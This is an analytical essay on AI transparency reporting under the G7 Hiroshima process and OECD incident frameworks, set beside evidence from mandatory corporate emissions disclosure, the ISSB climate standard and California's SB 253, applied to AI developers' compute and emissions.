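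Replies about testing were among the more specific. OpenAI, for example, wrote that more than 100 outside testers, speaking 45 languages between them, had tested GPT-4o before its release. Replies about privacy and accountability were more general, partly, according to Bogen and colleagues, because many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?" Even the detailed answers rarely included error rates or benchmark results, and most organisations didn't clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do.

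The most closely watched companies were not the most forthcoming. More than 30 of the 39 answers in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) do little more than direct readers to the company's own Transparency Hub and similar pages. Those pages may well contain the information, but Anthropic can change them at any time, so a reader who returns in a year may have no earlier version to compare them with.

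One question on incidents ends: "Does your organization share and report incident-related information publicly?" Here is how Google and OpenAI answered in April 2025:

| | Google | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic answer | Yes | Yes, "when appropriate" |
| Public channels | Company blog and the status page of its cloud service | Public posts about incidents with broader impact |
| Others informed | None named in this answer | Customers, partners, researchers, and regulators where the law requires it |
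| Example | One, by link | None |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |
| Number of incidents | None | None |

Both companies answered the question, but their answers don't show which had more incidents or what either would count as one. Anthropic's answer mentions an agreement to share information within the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which is not public disclosure. Future of Life Institute (2025) looked for a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic and found none, although it found regular public reports on misuse of the company's models.

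The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* describes comparability across the reports as "sometimes limited". Readers can compare compute, energy and incident numbers only when companies volunteer them. The second version of the form should help with the confusion over roles, because it has different questions for model developers, application developers and deployers. None of the changes the OECD announced adds a figure for compute, energy or incidents.

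### Defining an incident

Separately, the OECD published *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) to prepare for a common reporting format. The British trade association techUK summarises the draft definition of an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights, or damage to property or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet done so.

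Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the correct dose of a medicine. This is an incident if the patient takes it and falls ill, and a hazard if a pharmacist notices in time. If everyone publishes the two counts separately, a company is less likely to look bad for recording its near misses.

The common reporting framework that followed in 2025 has 29 criteria for describing an event, only some of them mandatory. A report is incomplete without the mandatory ones, but the OECD can't oblige anyone to file a report. Authorities in different countries could pool reports that share these criteria, but the optional ones will be comparable only where people choose to fill them in. The framework also isn't linked to the OECD's other template, the original Hiroshima questionnaire, which has a question on whether companies report incidents publicly but none on whether they use a common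 format.

### Counting incidents from the news

Nuclear power, aviation and medicine have long had incident reporting systems. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that nobody has yet set one up for AI on a wide scale. Most public counts therefore come from journalism. The largest is the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which processes news articles and groups those about the same event. In mid-November 2026 it listed a combined total of about 19,000 incidents and hazards.

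A database of this kind misses whatever reporters don't hear about. NRAT's Ukrainian summary of the OECD's work explains that information often stays confidential and that court cases and media reports give only a partial picture. A loan applicant wrongly rejected by an algorithm may never learn why, and the press is unlikely to report a near miss inside a laboratory. AI Incident Database (2026), a public archive of incidents, found that many recent scams imitated someone or something that local people trusted, which is one reason it needs sources in languages other than English. It also acknowledges that deepfake scams are prominent in its intake because they are prominent in the news.

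Even a database with no gaps in its news coverage would not give a rate, because

reported incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms that reach the press.

The number of reported incidents can double even as the risk per use halves. Suppose that in one year people use AI systems a billion times, one use in a million causes harm, and the press reports 5 per cent of the harms. That makes 1,000 harms and 50 reports. If use doubles the next year, the risk per use halves, and the press reports 10 per cent of the harms, there are still 1,000 harms but 100 reports.

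The OECD uses all AI news as a denominator. It says that incidents have had more media attention lately but have fallen as a share of that news. The share depends on how much other AI news there is, so a busy month of product launches would lower it without making anyone safer. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts incident coverage into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks each theme's share. This helps show what journalists are writing about, but the shares always add up to 100 per cent, so a surge of deepfake stories would make health incidents appear to decline even if their number hadn't changed.

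According to TIME, Mylius, a researcher who uses AI to classify such reports, is working with the AI Incident Database and others on ways to interpret them, borrowing from disease surveillance. Recorded cases of a disease rise when more people get tested, and epidemiologists can correct for this if they know how many tests there were. The equivalent for AI would be the number of users or requests, which developers mostly don't disclose.

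### Groundwork for law, or a replacement for it

Supporters see the Hiroshima form as a first step. An article published by the OECD argues that standard reporting creates a baseline of accountability and can inform later norms and standards, and likens the reports to the risk disclosures of large financial institutions. That comparison is generous to the reports, since banks disclose figures under prescribed rules and have supervisors who can check them. The more modest case that filing helps the companies themselves is easier to accept. In the OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, based on interviews with 11 of the first 19 filers, many companies said that getting their departments to agree on terms and responsibilities was as valuable as the published report. Some also used the report to show that they were ready for regulation. Sara Hooker, then head of research at the Canadian developer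 Cohere, questioned how actionable voluntary commitments would be in the long term, but MLex reports that she saw value in standardising some of the questions.

Critics worry that the form lets governments look active and companies look open, and so takes the pressure off both. There are some grounds for suspicion. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) notes that leading AI developers informed the framework's design, and in the interviews companies gave influence over regulation as one of their reasons for filing. When researchers presented a draft scoring system at a meeting in Tokyo, several participants strongly objected that rankings would distort incentives and discourage participation. They may be right, but if readers can't tell a good report from a poor one, a company gains little by writing a good one, and the unravelling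 that is supposed to press silent companies to disclose never starts. Bogen and colleagues suspect that companies may resist closer comparison if it would expose gaps in their practices.

Several governments have gone ahead with legal duties to report serious incidents. The charge that the form substitutes for law would be convincing if a government had shelved a law because of it. So far, law seems to have influenced the template rather than the other way round, since Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, reports that the companies stressed EU legislation as a source of their approach to governance.

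Governments could later make the form compulsory, as some have done with the ISSB's climate standard, but this would be worthwhile only if the questions first called for comparable answers. Bogen and colleagues recommend adding quantitative measures, setting minimum expectations for some answers, and having companies say which parts of a report have been independently audited. They also suggest that governments and large customers favour companies with meaningful reports when choosing suppliers. This would give Meta and xAI a commercial reason to file without a new disclosure law.

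## Company emissions reporting before and after it became compulsory

Companies first reported their greenhouse gas emissions voluntarily. Several governments then made reporting compulsory, as they could later do with the Hiroshima form, and researchers compared emissions before and after the change. Nobody has comparable evidence yet for AI disclosure, where most of the legal duties are new.

### What technology companies left out

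In *Harmonizing corporate carbon footprints*, Klaaßen and Stoll (2021) checked the 2019 emissions figures of 56 large technology companies, 22 in software and services and 34 in hardware. The companies reported a combined 360 million tonnes of CO2e. Klaaßen and Stoll put the total at 751 million, a difference of 391 million tonnes, which is roughly what Australia emits in a year. The whole gap is in scope 3 because Klaaßen and Stoll assumed that the companies had reported scopes 1 and 2 correctly.

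Half of the companies gave lower scope 3 figures in their own reports than they gave to CDP, a non-profit that collects climate data through a voluntary questionnaire. According to the Associated Press article *Study says tech firms underreport their carbon footprint* (2021), Stoll named IBM as a company that reported different footprints to different audiences, and Alphabet as one whose figures were consistent but incomplete. CDP publishes a score for each company but shares the full answers only with investors who have signed up, so a company can earn a good public score with one set of figures and publish a smaller total in its own report.

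Many companies also omitted whole categories of emissions. For example, 43 per cent gave no figure for the use of the products they sold, and 30 per cent gave none for the goods and services they bought. Klaaßen and Stoll filled such gaps with the median figure from similar companies. Take a hypothetical hardware maker that puts 1.0 million tonnes in its own report, tells CDP 1.4 million, and leaves out its purchases. If it spends $5 billion on them and the median rival's purchases cause 200 grams per dollar, the missing category comes to 1.0 million tonnes and the corrected footprint is

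1.0 + (1.4 − 1.0) + 1.0 = 2.4 million tonnes.

This method tends to produce high totals because it never revises a company's figure downwards and treats a category as missing unless the company says it has no such emissions. On the other hand, the sample includes only companies that answered CDP's questionnaire, and those that didn't are unlikely to report more fully. The discrepancies between companies' own reports and their CDP answers don't depend on any estimate, since both figures come from the company.

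The errors also varied widely between companies, which makes footprints harder to compare than a uniform shortfall would. Correcting the figures raised one company's footprint by 0.06 per cent and multiplied another's by 185, with a median factor of about four. Microsoft, Google and Apple had gaps of less than 20 per cent. Software companies that followed the Global Reporting Initiative, a widely used voluntary standard, left out more than other software companies, although the reverse was true for hardware companies. More recently, NewClimate Institute (2026) warned that market-based accounting can produce reported scope 3 reductions without real cuts in emissions.

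### What happened when reporting became a duty

Most studies of reporting mandates use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in emissions among firms that a rule covers with the change among similar firms that it doesn't cover. If emissions fall by 12 per cent in the covered group and 4 per cent in the other, the rule's estimated effect is a fall of about 8 per cent, provided that emissions in the two groups would have changed at the same rate without the rule.

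Since October 2013, the United Kingdom has required listed companies to include their scope 1 and 2 emissions in their annual reports, along with a ratio of emissions to a measure of activity, such as sales. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared these companies with listed companies in other western European countries from 2009 to 2018. The British companies cut their direct emissions by about 8 per cent relative to the others. Their emissions per unit of sales fell by about 10 per cent, and their gross margins didn't change significantly.

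The data behind this result are unusually good. Power stations and factories in the EU's carbon market already had to report their emissions to a public register, and accredited outside verifiers checked the figures. Downar and colleagues traced each site to its ultimate owner and added up the emissions, so their result doesn't depend on what companies wrote in their annual reports. The size of the effect is less certain. A 2020 draft of the paper put the fall in emissions at 14 to 18 per cent and the rise in production costs at 9 per cent.

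The United States required individual sites to report their emissions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started its Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program in 2010 with more than 6,200 industrial facilities, which together produced about half of the country's emissions. Most had never disclosed their emissions before. Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, compared them with Canadian facilities, which had been disclosing since 2004. American facilities' emissions fell by 7.9 per cent after the EPA published the data. Tomar found that firms invested more and did not simply cut production or move it abroad.

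Facilities began measuring emissions in January 2010 and had to send EPA their first reports by the end of September 2011. EPA published the reports in January 2012. This gap allows a rare test of whether reporting only to a regulator cuts emissions. Tomar found no significant fall when facilities started measuring and reporting to EPA alone. This suggests that regulator-only reporting may do little to cut emissions, but the evidence isn't strong, because Tomar had to estimate emissions for the years before 2010 and EPA held the first reports for less than four months before publishing them.

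*The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) compared American power plants above the reporting threshold of 25,000 tonnes of CO2 a year with plants below it. Emission rates fell by 7 per cent at the plants that had to report, but companies that owned both kinds of plant shifted emissions to the exempt ones. Emissions at some small exempt plants rose by at least 25 per cent, according to NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021).

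Because the exempt plants are much smaller, a large percentage rise in their emissions adds relatively few tonnes. Suppose a company owns a plant that emits a million tonnes a year and an exempt plant that emits 20,000. A 7 per cent fall at the large plant cuts 70,000 tonnes, while a 25 per cent rise at the small one adds 5,000. This shift would cancel only a fourteenth of the reduction, but shifting would cancel far more if companies had many exempt plants.

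The broadest study covers environmental, social and governance (ESG) reporting, of which emissions are only one part. Krueger, Sautner and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Mandatory ESG Disclosure around the World*, measured stock liquidity, or how easily investors can trade a company's shares without moving the price. Liquidity tends to improve when investors worry less that other traders know more than they do. It rose after countries introduced mandates, and rose most where government bodies imposed the rule and companies couldn't opt out by explaining why they hadn't complied.

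An earlier version of the study also examined the reports themselves, although this is not evidence about emissions. It covered 25 countries that introduced mandates between 2000 and 2017, according to the Institute for Public Relations' summary, *The Effects of Mandatory ESG Disclosure Around the World*. Krueger and colleagues found that the mandates made ESG reports more widely available and better, especially among companies with poor ESG performance. In the unravelling models with disclosure costs, these are the companies that should stay silent when disclosure is voluntary.

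| Rule | More firms reporting | Better or more comparable reports | Lower emissions | Emissions shifted elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK listed companies, 2013 | Little room to rise, as over two-thirds already answered CDP | No calculation method prescribed | About 8% | Shifts outside Europe not measured |
| US industrial facilities, 2010 | Yes, most were new to disclosure | Methods prescribed, but no outside audit | 7.9% | No sign of moves abroad |
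| US power plants, 2010 | Not measured | Not measured | 7% in emission rates | Yes, to exempt plants |
| ESG mandates in 25 countries | Yes | Yes | Not measured | Not measured |

An unenforced mandate may not be enough to raise uptake. *Climate Disclosure Regimes Offer Insights for Future US Policy* (Dewey, 2026) found that after a court paused California's rule on climate-risk reports, about 145 of the more than 4,000 companies in scope filed one anyway. Still, roughly half of those 145 appeared to be reporting such risks publicly for the first time.

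### Learning from competitors' figures

Tomar's explanation for why compulsory reporting lowers emissions is benchmarking, in which managers use their competitors' figures to judge their own. The manager of a cement works who knows only her own emissions can't tell whether 0.8 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of cement is good or bad. If she learns that similar works emit 0.6, she knows that a cut is possible. The American data often include figures for individual boilers or furnaces, so she may also see how her competitors achieve lower emissions.

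Tomar found several patterns that fit this explanation. After publication, the spread of emissions within industries narrowed by 20 to 31 per cent, and facilities that emitted more than their peers for the same output made larger cuts. The second pattern appears when Tomar ranks plants using data that competitors could already see, but not when the ranking uses more recent data that EPA hadn't yet published. Regression to the mean, in which a plant tends to do better after an unusually bad year, wouldn't explain that difference.

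Facilities cut emissions more if their owners regularly looked up competitors' financial filings. Cuts were also largest at facilities whose industrial processes had initially differed most from their peers', and which therefore had the most to learn from them. Afterwards, facilities shared more processes with their low-carbon peers and fewer with their high-carbon ones.

Benchmarking explains how managers found savings but not why they wanted them. SMU Cox, Tomar's business school, reports that he had expected to find direct pressure from investors, environmental groups and regulators, but he found no strong evidence of pressure from capital markets, customers or the public. The effect was larger where the senators for a facility's state favoured climate action, which suggests that companies were worried about future laws.

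Yang and colleagues disagree with Tomar about the role of investors. They found larger falls at power plants with publicly traded owners and attribute this to public or shareholder pressure. Listed companies may also be larger and more exposed to politicians, so the result doesn't settle whether that pressure was responsible. Yang's explanation and Tomar's could each be right for different rules. A company-wide total in an annual report, as in Britain, is more useful to investors than to engineers, while boiler-level data are more useful to engineers. Tomar accepts that a rule written for investors could cut emissions in another way.

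### Objections to the estimates

One objection to the British results is that many of the companies had already disclosed their emissions. More than two-thirds answered CDP's questionnaire, and anyone could, with some effort, have added up the emissions of their European sites from the public register. Downar and colleagues reply that CDP answers follow no binding standard, and that a total in the annual report is much easier to find and harder to ignore. They also cite Grewal (2021), who studied only companies that already answered CDP and still found that the British ones made larger cuts after the law. The objection applies less to the American results, because most facilities there were disclosing for the first time.

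Other policies are harder to rule out. The EU's carbon market entered a new phase in 2013, the same year as the British law, though Downar and colleagues argue that this affected both groups alike. British power producers also paid a separate charge on their emissions, which gave them another reason to cut them. The study counts only direct emissions, so cleaner grid electricity doesn't lower the totals of the companies that bought it. But the same British law introduced other environmental reporting duties, which Downar and colleagues concede may have contributed to the fall in emissions.

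In the United States, cheap shale gas was displacing coal in power stations during the same years. Tomar allows for separate trends in each industry, but a comparison with Canada may not remove the effect of cheap gas, which was stronger in the United States. The power-plant study has a similar weakness, since plants that emit less than 25,000 tonnes a year are unlikely to burn much coal and so had less to gain from switching to gas. The three studies share few of these weaknesses, yet all find an effect of 7 or 8 per cent, which makes it less likely that the whole effect results from flaws in their design.

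The American facilities also report their own figures. EPA checks the reports electronically and can impose fines of up to $37,500 a day, but by the time of Tomar's study it had never taken enforcement action under the program. Some of the fall could therefore reflect changes in how facilities reported, although EPA prescribes the methods and requires the largest units to measure emissions continuously. The British result is less likely to have this problem, because outsiders had verified the same data in the same way before and after the law.

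Of the objections to compulsory reporting, these studies address the cost to small firms least well. The British study covers listed companies with large industrial sites, so its finding on margins is weak evidence about a business with 50 employees. The American program limits the burden by exempting most small emitters and letting smaller units calculate emissions from the fuel they burn. Continuous monitoring has a fixed cost of $25,000 to $75,000, which would be much harder for a small plant to absorb. However, the exemption also lets companies shift emissions to plants below the reporting threshold. Smaller listed companies may benefit somewhat from disclosure, since *The Effects of Mandatory ESG Disclosure Around the World* found larger gains in liquidity among firms about which investors had less information.

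### The American program is in limbo

In September 2025 EPA proposed to end reporting for 46 of the program's 47 source categories, which would make 2024 the last year of data for most of its more than 8,000 reporters. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) justifies this by stating that the program has "no material impact" on the agency's core mission of improving health and the environment. Tomar's estimate suggests that the impact is material, because a 7.9 per cent fall, if applied evenly to the 3.2 billion tonnes that facilities reported for 2010, would amount to about 250 million tonnes a year.

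The proposal was still not final in autumn 2026, so the duty to report remained in force. EPA had moved the deadline for 2025 data from March to October 2026, and then to 10 March 2027 (EPA, 2026). Data for 2026 are due three weeks later. Two environmental groups sued over the second delay, according to National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again*, and senators from both parties asked EPA to withdraw the proposal.

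Some of the businesses that must report also want to keep at least part of the federal program. They told EPA that it helps them meet foreign legal requirements and show that American products have low emissions, according to National Law Review's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*. At least nine states also draw on the federal rules for their own programs. Some, such as New Jersey, could lose their measurement methods if the federal rules disappear, while California has tied its program to fixed versions of those rules.

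The program already matters for some data centres, because it covers fuel burned on site. A gas-fired plant that emits about 0.45 kilograms of CO2 per kilowatt-hour would pass the 25,000-tonne threshold if it produced a little over 6 megawatts all year, and a large AI data centre needs far more power than that. If a data centre buys its electricity from the grid, the emissions appear in the power station's report instead.

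### What carries over to AI developers

Benchmarking requires many similar sites, detailed figures and a common method. AI models are poorly suited to this because only a handful of companies train the largest ones, and the per-prompt figures that Google, OpenAI and Mistral published measured different things. Data centres are much more like the factories Tomar studied. There are thousands of them, they do similar work, and an operator who learned that a competitor cools the same chips with half the energy would have good reason to find out how.

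Computing is also easier to move than electricity generation. A power company can shift output only among the plants it owns, whereas a developer can send a training run to another country or rent chips from somebody else. Klaaßen and Stoll mention cloud services as one way companies move emissions to suppliers. For a developer, this moves them from scope 2 to scope 3, where technology companies' reports had the largest gaps. A duty that covers all the computing a developer uses, wherever it takes place, would be harder to avoid than one that applies to each site above a threshold. Tan, Luo and Su's *Mandatory GHG disclosure and corporate emissions* found that mandates lower scope 3 emissions too, which is some reassurance, but a fall in the reported figure may not be real because scope 3 reports are so incomplete.

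If a developer's electricity use grows by 30 per cent a year, growth cancels a one-off saving of 8 per cent in about four months. Disclosure could still slow the increase, but readers would need both total energy use and energy per unit of work to see it. The British law similarly requires both a total and a ratio. Researchers would also struggle to measure the effect, because a law in California or the EU would cover most of the leading developers at once, leaving few similar companies to compare them with.

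Benchmarking could backfire for training compute. Companies generally want to emit less than their competitors but have more computing power, so a developer that learns it has fallen behind may buy more chips. Regulators who want compute figures for safety reasons don't need competitors to see them, and Tomar's doubts about regulator-only reporting matter less when the aim is oversight rather than reducing the reported figure.

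The nearest evidence on incidents comes from mining. An American law required mining companies to disclose accidents and safety citations in their annual reports, although a regulator already published the same information. Downar and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Christensen and others which found that the mines became safer. Unlike a mining company, whose citations come from inspectors, an AI developer that finds and counts its own incidents can improve its record just by looking for fewer problems.

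## The ISSB climate standard as a common baseline

Britain and the United States each wrote an emissions rule with its own thresholds and methods, and a company that sells AI worldwide could face dozens of such rules. The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) has written a common climate standard that governments can adopt instead. The board belongs to the IFRS Foundation, whose accounting rules well over 100 countries already use.

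### From voluntary recommendations to a standard

The ISSB's work builds on the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, which the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, set up in 2015. In 2017 the Task Force recommended 11 disclosures under four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. By October 2023, according to its last status report, more than 4,800 organisations supported the recommendations. Of the public companies the Task Force reviewed, 58 per cent had made at least five of the disclosures for 2022, but only 4 per cent had made all 11. Not every company in the review was a supporter, but supporting the recommendations was clearly much easier than following them.

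The Task Force has disbanded, but its format is still in use. Nearly all of the roughly 145 companies that voluntarily filed climate-risk reports in California used it, although Dewey notes that the law also accepted the ISSB's format. The reports were narrative and didn't quantify the possible financial impact of the risks they described.

In June 2023 the ISSB issued two standards that keep the four headings. IFRS S1 covers sustainability risks and opportunities in general, and IFRS S2 covers climate. S2 requires companies to disclose emissions in all three scopes, according to Mondaq's *International Sustainability And Climate Standards*. Companies must measure them under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol unless their own regulator prescribes another method. For scope 2, they must report the location-based figure, along with any information about power contracts that readers need to understand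 it, so a company can't report only a market-based figure of zero. For scope 3, a company must state which categories of emissions its total includes, though it may leave scope 3 out in its first year.

All of this is subject to materiality, so a company may omit information that could not reasonably be expected to influence investors' decisions. A developer whose electricity bill runs to billions of dollars would find it hard to argue that its energy use is immaterial, but the energy used by one of its models might well be immaterial.

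### What "global baseline" means

The ISSB can't oblige anyone to report, so its standards bind companies only where a government or regulator adopts them. The ISSB designed its global baseline for investors, so a jurisdiction may want to add requirements, for example on a company's effects on its neighbours. The International Organization of Securities Commissions, whose members regulate markets in 130 jurisdictions, endorsed the standards in 2023 and asked those members to "adopt, apply or otherwise be informed by" them. The IFRS Foundation's *IFRS inaugural jurisdictional guide* repeats this phrase, which allows a regulator to adopt the standards in full, adopt parts of them, or merely permit companies to use them. The regulator also decides which companies must report and when.

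S&P Global's *May 2026* (2026) counted 28 jurisdictions that had adopted the standards in April. Its *August 2026* (2026) counted 35 that had adopted them by 22 July, and another 11 that planned to. Both counts of adopters include jurisdictions where reporting is voluntary. In November the Governance & Accountability Institute's *Making the Standards Work Together* (2026) reported more than 45 jurisdictions "adopting or moving to adopt", roughly the total of S&P Global's two groups in August.

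The best breakdown of full and partial adoption dates from June 2025, when the IFRS Foundation (2025) counted 36 jurisdictions that had adopted the standards or were taking steps to do so, and published detailed profiles of 17. Fourteen of those aimed for full adoption, two covered climate only and one was more selective, according to XBRL International's *Global adoption map shows ISSB Standards gaining ground* (2025). Another 16 were finalising their decisions. ESG Today's *IFRS Says 36 Jurisdictions Are Moving Towards Using ISSB Sustainability Reporting Standards* reports that 12 of these had published standards that were fully aligned or designed to have much the same results. Three proposed to use a significant portion of the ISSB's text, and one was considering allowing its use.

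Jurisdictions that follow the ISSB standards closely can still make local changes that make reports harder to compare. Britain based its standards on the ISSB's, but listed companies may depart from them if they explain why. Legal 500's *The UK's New ISSB-based Sustainability Reporting Rules For Listed Companies* (2026) notes that the regulator had first proposed to make the climate disclosures mandatory for most listed companies. The rules apply from 2027, with scope 3 reporting deferred by a year. S&P Global's *March 2026 — European Commission proposes EU Taxonomy revisions* (2026) explains that companies using the British standards voluntarily can omit scope 3 indefinitely.

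Suppose a listed company and a private one each emit 100,000 tonnes in scopes 1 and 2 and 1 million tonnes in scope 3. In 2029 the listed company would report 1.1 million tonnes if it follows the standard in full, while the private company would report 100,000 under the same standard.

Brazil's listed companies were due to start mandatory ISSB reporting for 2026, but in June the securities regulator let them opt out if they explain why. Companies that report must still use the ISSB's standards, so their figures should remain comparable. A Brazilian industry average will be less reliable, though, because the companies with the worst figures have the most reason to opt out.

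Nigeria adopted the standards without modification but has postponed mandatory reporting by a year, to 2028. In *Fourteen Months to Go*, Oyerinde and Olatubosun find little public evidence that companies are ready. South Korea, by contrast, has extended its 2028 reporting requirement to more companies by cutting the asset threshold from 30 trillion won to 10 trillion. It cited the effect of conflict in the Middle East on energy prices.

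### Europe and the United States

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive requires broader disclosure than the baseline. Under its principle of double materiality, companies must report both how sustainability issues affect them and how they affect people and the environment. A data centre's effect on a town's water supply could therefore be reportable even if it would not matter to investors.

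The directive now covers far fewer companies than the EU first intended. The EU delayed reporting in 2025, and cuts that took effect in March 2026 limited the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover. According to Dewey, roughly 80 per cent of previously covered companies are now exempt. A non-EU group must report if its EU turnover exceeds €450 million and it has an EU subsidiary or branch with more than €200 million in turnover. The EU also revised the reporting standards in July, aiming to make them as compatible as possible with global ones.

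The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a climate rule in March 2024 that would have required public companies to report climate risks, and some large ones to report emissions. Industry groups, states and non-profits sued, the SEC paused the rule, and it never took effect. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind it, saying it was too costly and exceeded the agency's legal powers. Even if it had taken effect, the rule would not have brought the United States into the ISSB baseline, because the SEC had declined to accept ISSB reports as an alternative, according to Linklaters' *Countries adopting ISSB standards*.

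California's SB 253 applies to American companies, public or private, that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Their first reports on scope 1 and 2 emissions were due on 10 November 2026, and scope 3 reports were to follow in 2027. A companion law, SB 261, requires climate-risk reports from companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Business groups challenged both laws as compelled speech, and a federal appeals court ruled the day before the deadline. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the court held that scope 1 and 2 figures are facts about a company's own operations that bear on investment, so they count as commercial speech, which a state can regulate more easily. The court also credited studies that found emissions cuts of about 7 to 8 per cent under mandatory reporting,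 the same range as the British and American estimates.

The court applied a much stricter test to the scope 3 requirement because it concerns the conduct of other companies, and found it likely unconstitutional. National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026) reports that the court saw no evidence in the record that mandatory scope 3 reporting reduces emissions. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Upholds California’s Scope 1 and Scope 2 Emissions Reporting Requirements* explains that the court also noted that companies may have to rely on third-party estimates. That criticism is fair, given the gaps Klaaßen and Stoll found in technology companies' scope 3 reports, but a duty to report is one way to close such gaps.

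The ruling is preliminary. A lower court must now decide whether SB 253 can stand without its scope 3 provision. If it can't, the duty to report scopes 1 and 2 could be struck down too. The higher court also found all of SB 261 likely unconstitutional.

| Regime | Who must report | Scopes 1 and 2 | Scope 3 | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFRS S2 | Set by each jurisdiction | Yes, if material | Yes, if material, after a year's grace | 35 adopters in July 2026 |
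| EU directive | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover | Yes, if material | Yes, if material | Revised standards apply from 2027 |
| SEC climate rule | Public companies | Some large companies | No | Never took effect |
| California's SB 253 | More than $1 billion revenue | Yes | Likely unconstitutional | First reports due 10 November 2026 |

### The revision of the purchased-electricity rules

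These regimes draw on the Greenhouse Gas Protocol for their emissions methods, so its unfinished revision of scope 2 could affect all of them. Hourly matching, the most disputed proposal, could greatly change market-based figures.

A data centre that draws 10 megawatts around the clock uses 240 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day. If its owner buys certificates for 240 MWh a day of solar power, generated over ten daytime hours, its market-based emissions are zero under annual matching. Under hourly matching, the certificates cover only the 100 MWh used in those ten hours. At 0.35 kilograms of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, the other 140 MWh produce 49 tonnes of CO2 a day, or about 18,000 tonnes a year.

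The Protocol may not adopt hourly matching, and the ISSB's baseline is partly protected if it does. IFRS S2 refers to the 2004 edition of the Protocol's corporate standard, so a new edition would not change S2 until the ISSB amended it. Hourly matching also wouldn't affect the location-based figure that S2 requires, but it would affect the market-based claims that companies make alongside that figure, which are often the ones in their press releases.

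### Which AI developers the rules cover

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are listed companies that already report scope 1 and 2 emissions. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in mid-2026, and Anthropic followed later in the year. OpenAI remains private, but SB 253 applies to companies based on revenue, whether or not they are listed. Fortune's *AI giants are quiet on climate* (2026) therefore expected the AI newcomers to have to report in California, and reported that Anthropic was working with Watershed, a carbon accounting company.

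American developers can also come under ISSB-based rules through foreign subsidiaries or listings, as the Governance & Accountability Institute points out. Among Chinese developers, Alibaba is listed in Hong Kong, where climate reporting is mandatory, but DeepSeek is not listed anywhere. Smaller developers may fall outside all of these regimes. A European start-up could train a powerful model on rented chips long before it had 1,000 employees.

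### Rented computing

When a developer rents computing instead of using its own data centre, the emissions from the electricity normally count as its scope 3 emissions instead of scope 2, and the cloud company reports them under its own scope 2. The 3.7 GWh training run in Iowa would cause the same 1,300 tonnes of emissions either way, but SB 253 would currently require the developer to report them only if it used its own data centre.

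Suppose a developer uses 10 terawatt-hours a year, 90 per cent of it in rented data centres, on grids that emit an average of 0.35 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. Its computing causes 3.5 million tonnes of emissions. It reports 350,000 tonnes in California, and the other 3.15 million appear in its suppliers' reports, mixed with the emissions from their other customers. If the suppliers report too, the companies' scope 2 figures add up to the full total, but a reader can't tell how much the developer caused.

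Anthropic's computing arrangements show how blurred the line can be. The company rents computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* describes a newer arrangement, Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide the site and power and run the data centre day to day, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity. Anthropic's *Covering electricity price increases* makes commitments for data centres that partners develop for the company's own workloads, but says the company is still exploring what to do about capacity it leases in existing data centres.

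Some of Anthropic's planned data centres will run on gas turbines at the site. The emissions would fall in scope 1 if Anthropic controlled the turbines, in scope 2 if it bought their electricity, and in scope 3 if it bought only computing. The revised EU standards let companies draw this boundary by either financial or operational control, so two developers with identical contracts could report different figures. The boundary matters more after the American court ruling, because a developer can now move emissions out of the surviving part of SB 253 by changing who runs the building.

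### Company totals

A large technology company's emissions total does not show how much comes from AI. Alphabet's 15.1 million tonnes of location-based scope 2 emissions for 2025 cover search, video and cloud customers as well as its own AI, and the Iowa training run would make up less than 0.01% of that total. Neither IFRS S2 nor SB 253 requires a breakdown by product. Producing one would take judgement, because the same servers may handle both AI and non-AI requests, and Alphabet's cloud business also runs models for other developers, including Anthropic.

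For a company that works almost entirely on AI, the total would be far more informative. But such a company tends to rent its computing, so most of its emissions are in scope 3. Adopting IFRS S2 in the United States would help by bringing those emissions into the developer's own report, though many of the figures would be suppliers' estimates. None of these climate rules requires a company to report training compute.

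### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, known as an S-1, and investors can sue if the statement misleads them. Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on 26 October 2026. The filing contained a lot of information about computing, nearly all of it in dollars.

The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. Serving customers cost $2.38 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and internal use, but Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides shared computing costs. Anthropic names four families of chips but doesn't give the share of each or any figure in gigawatts.

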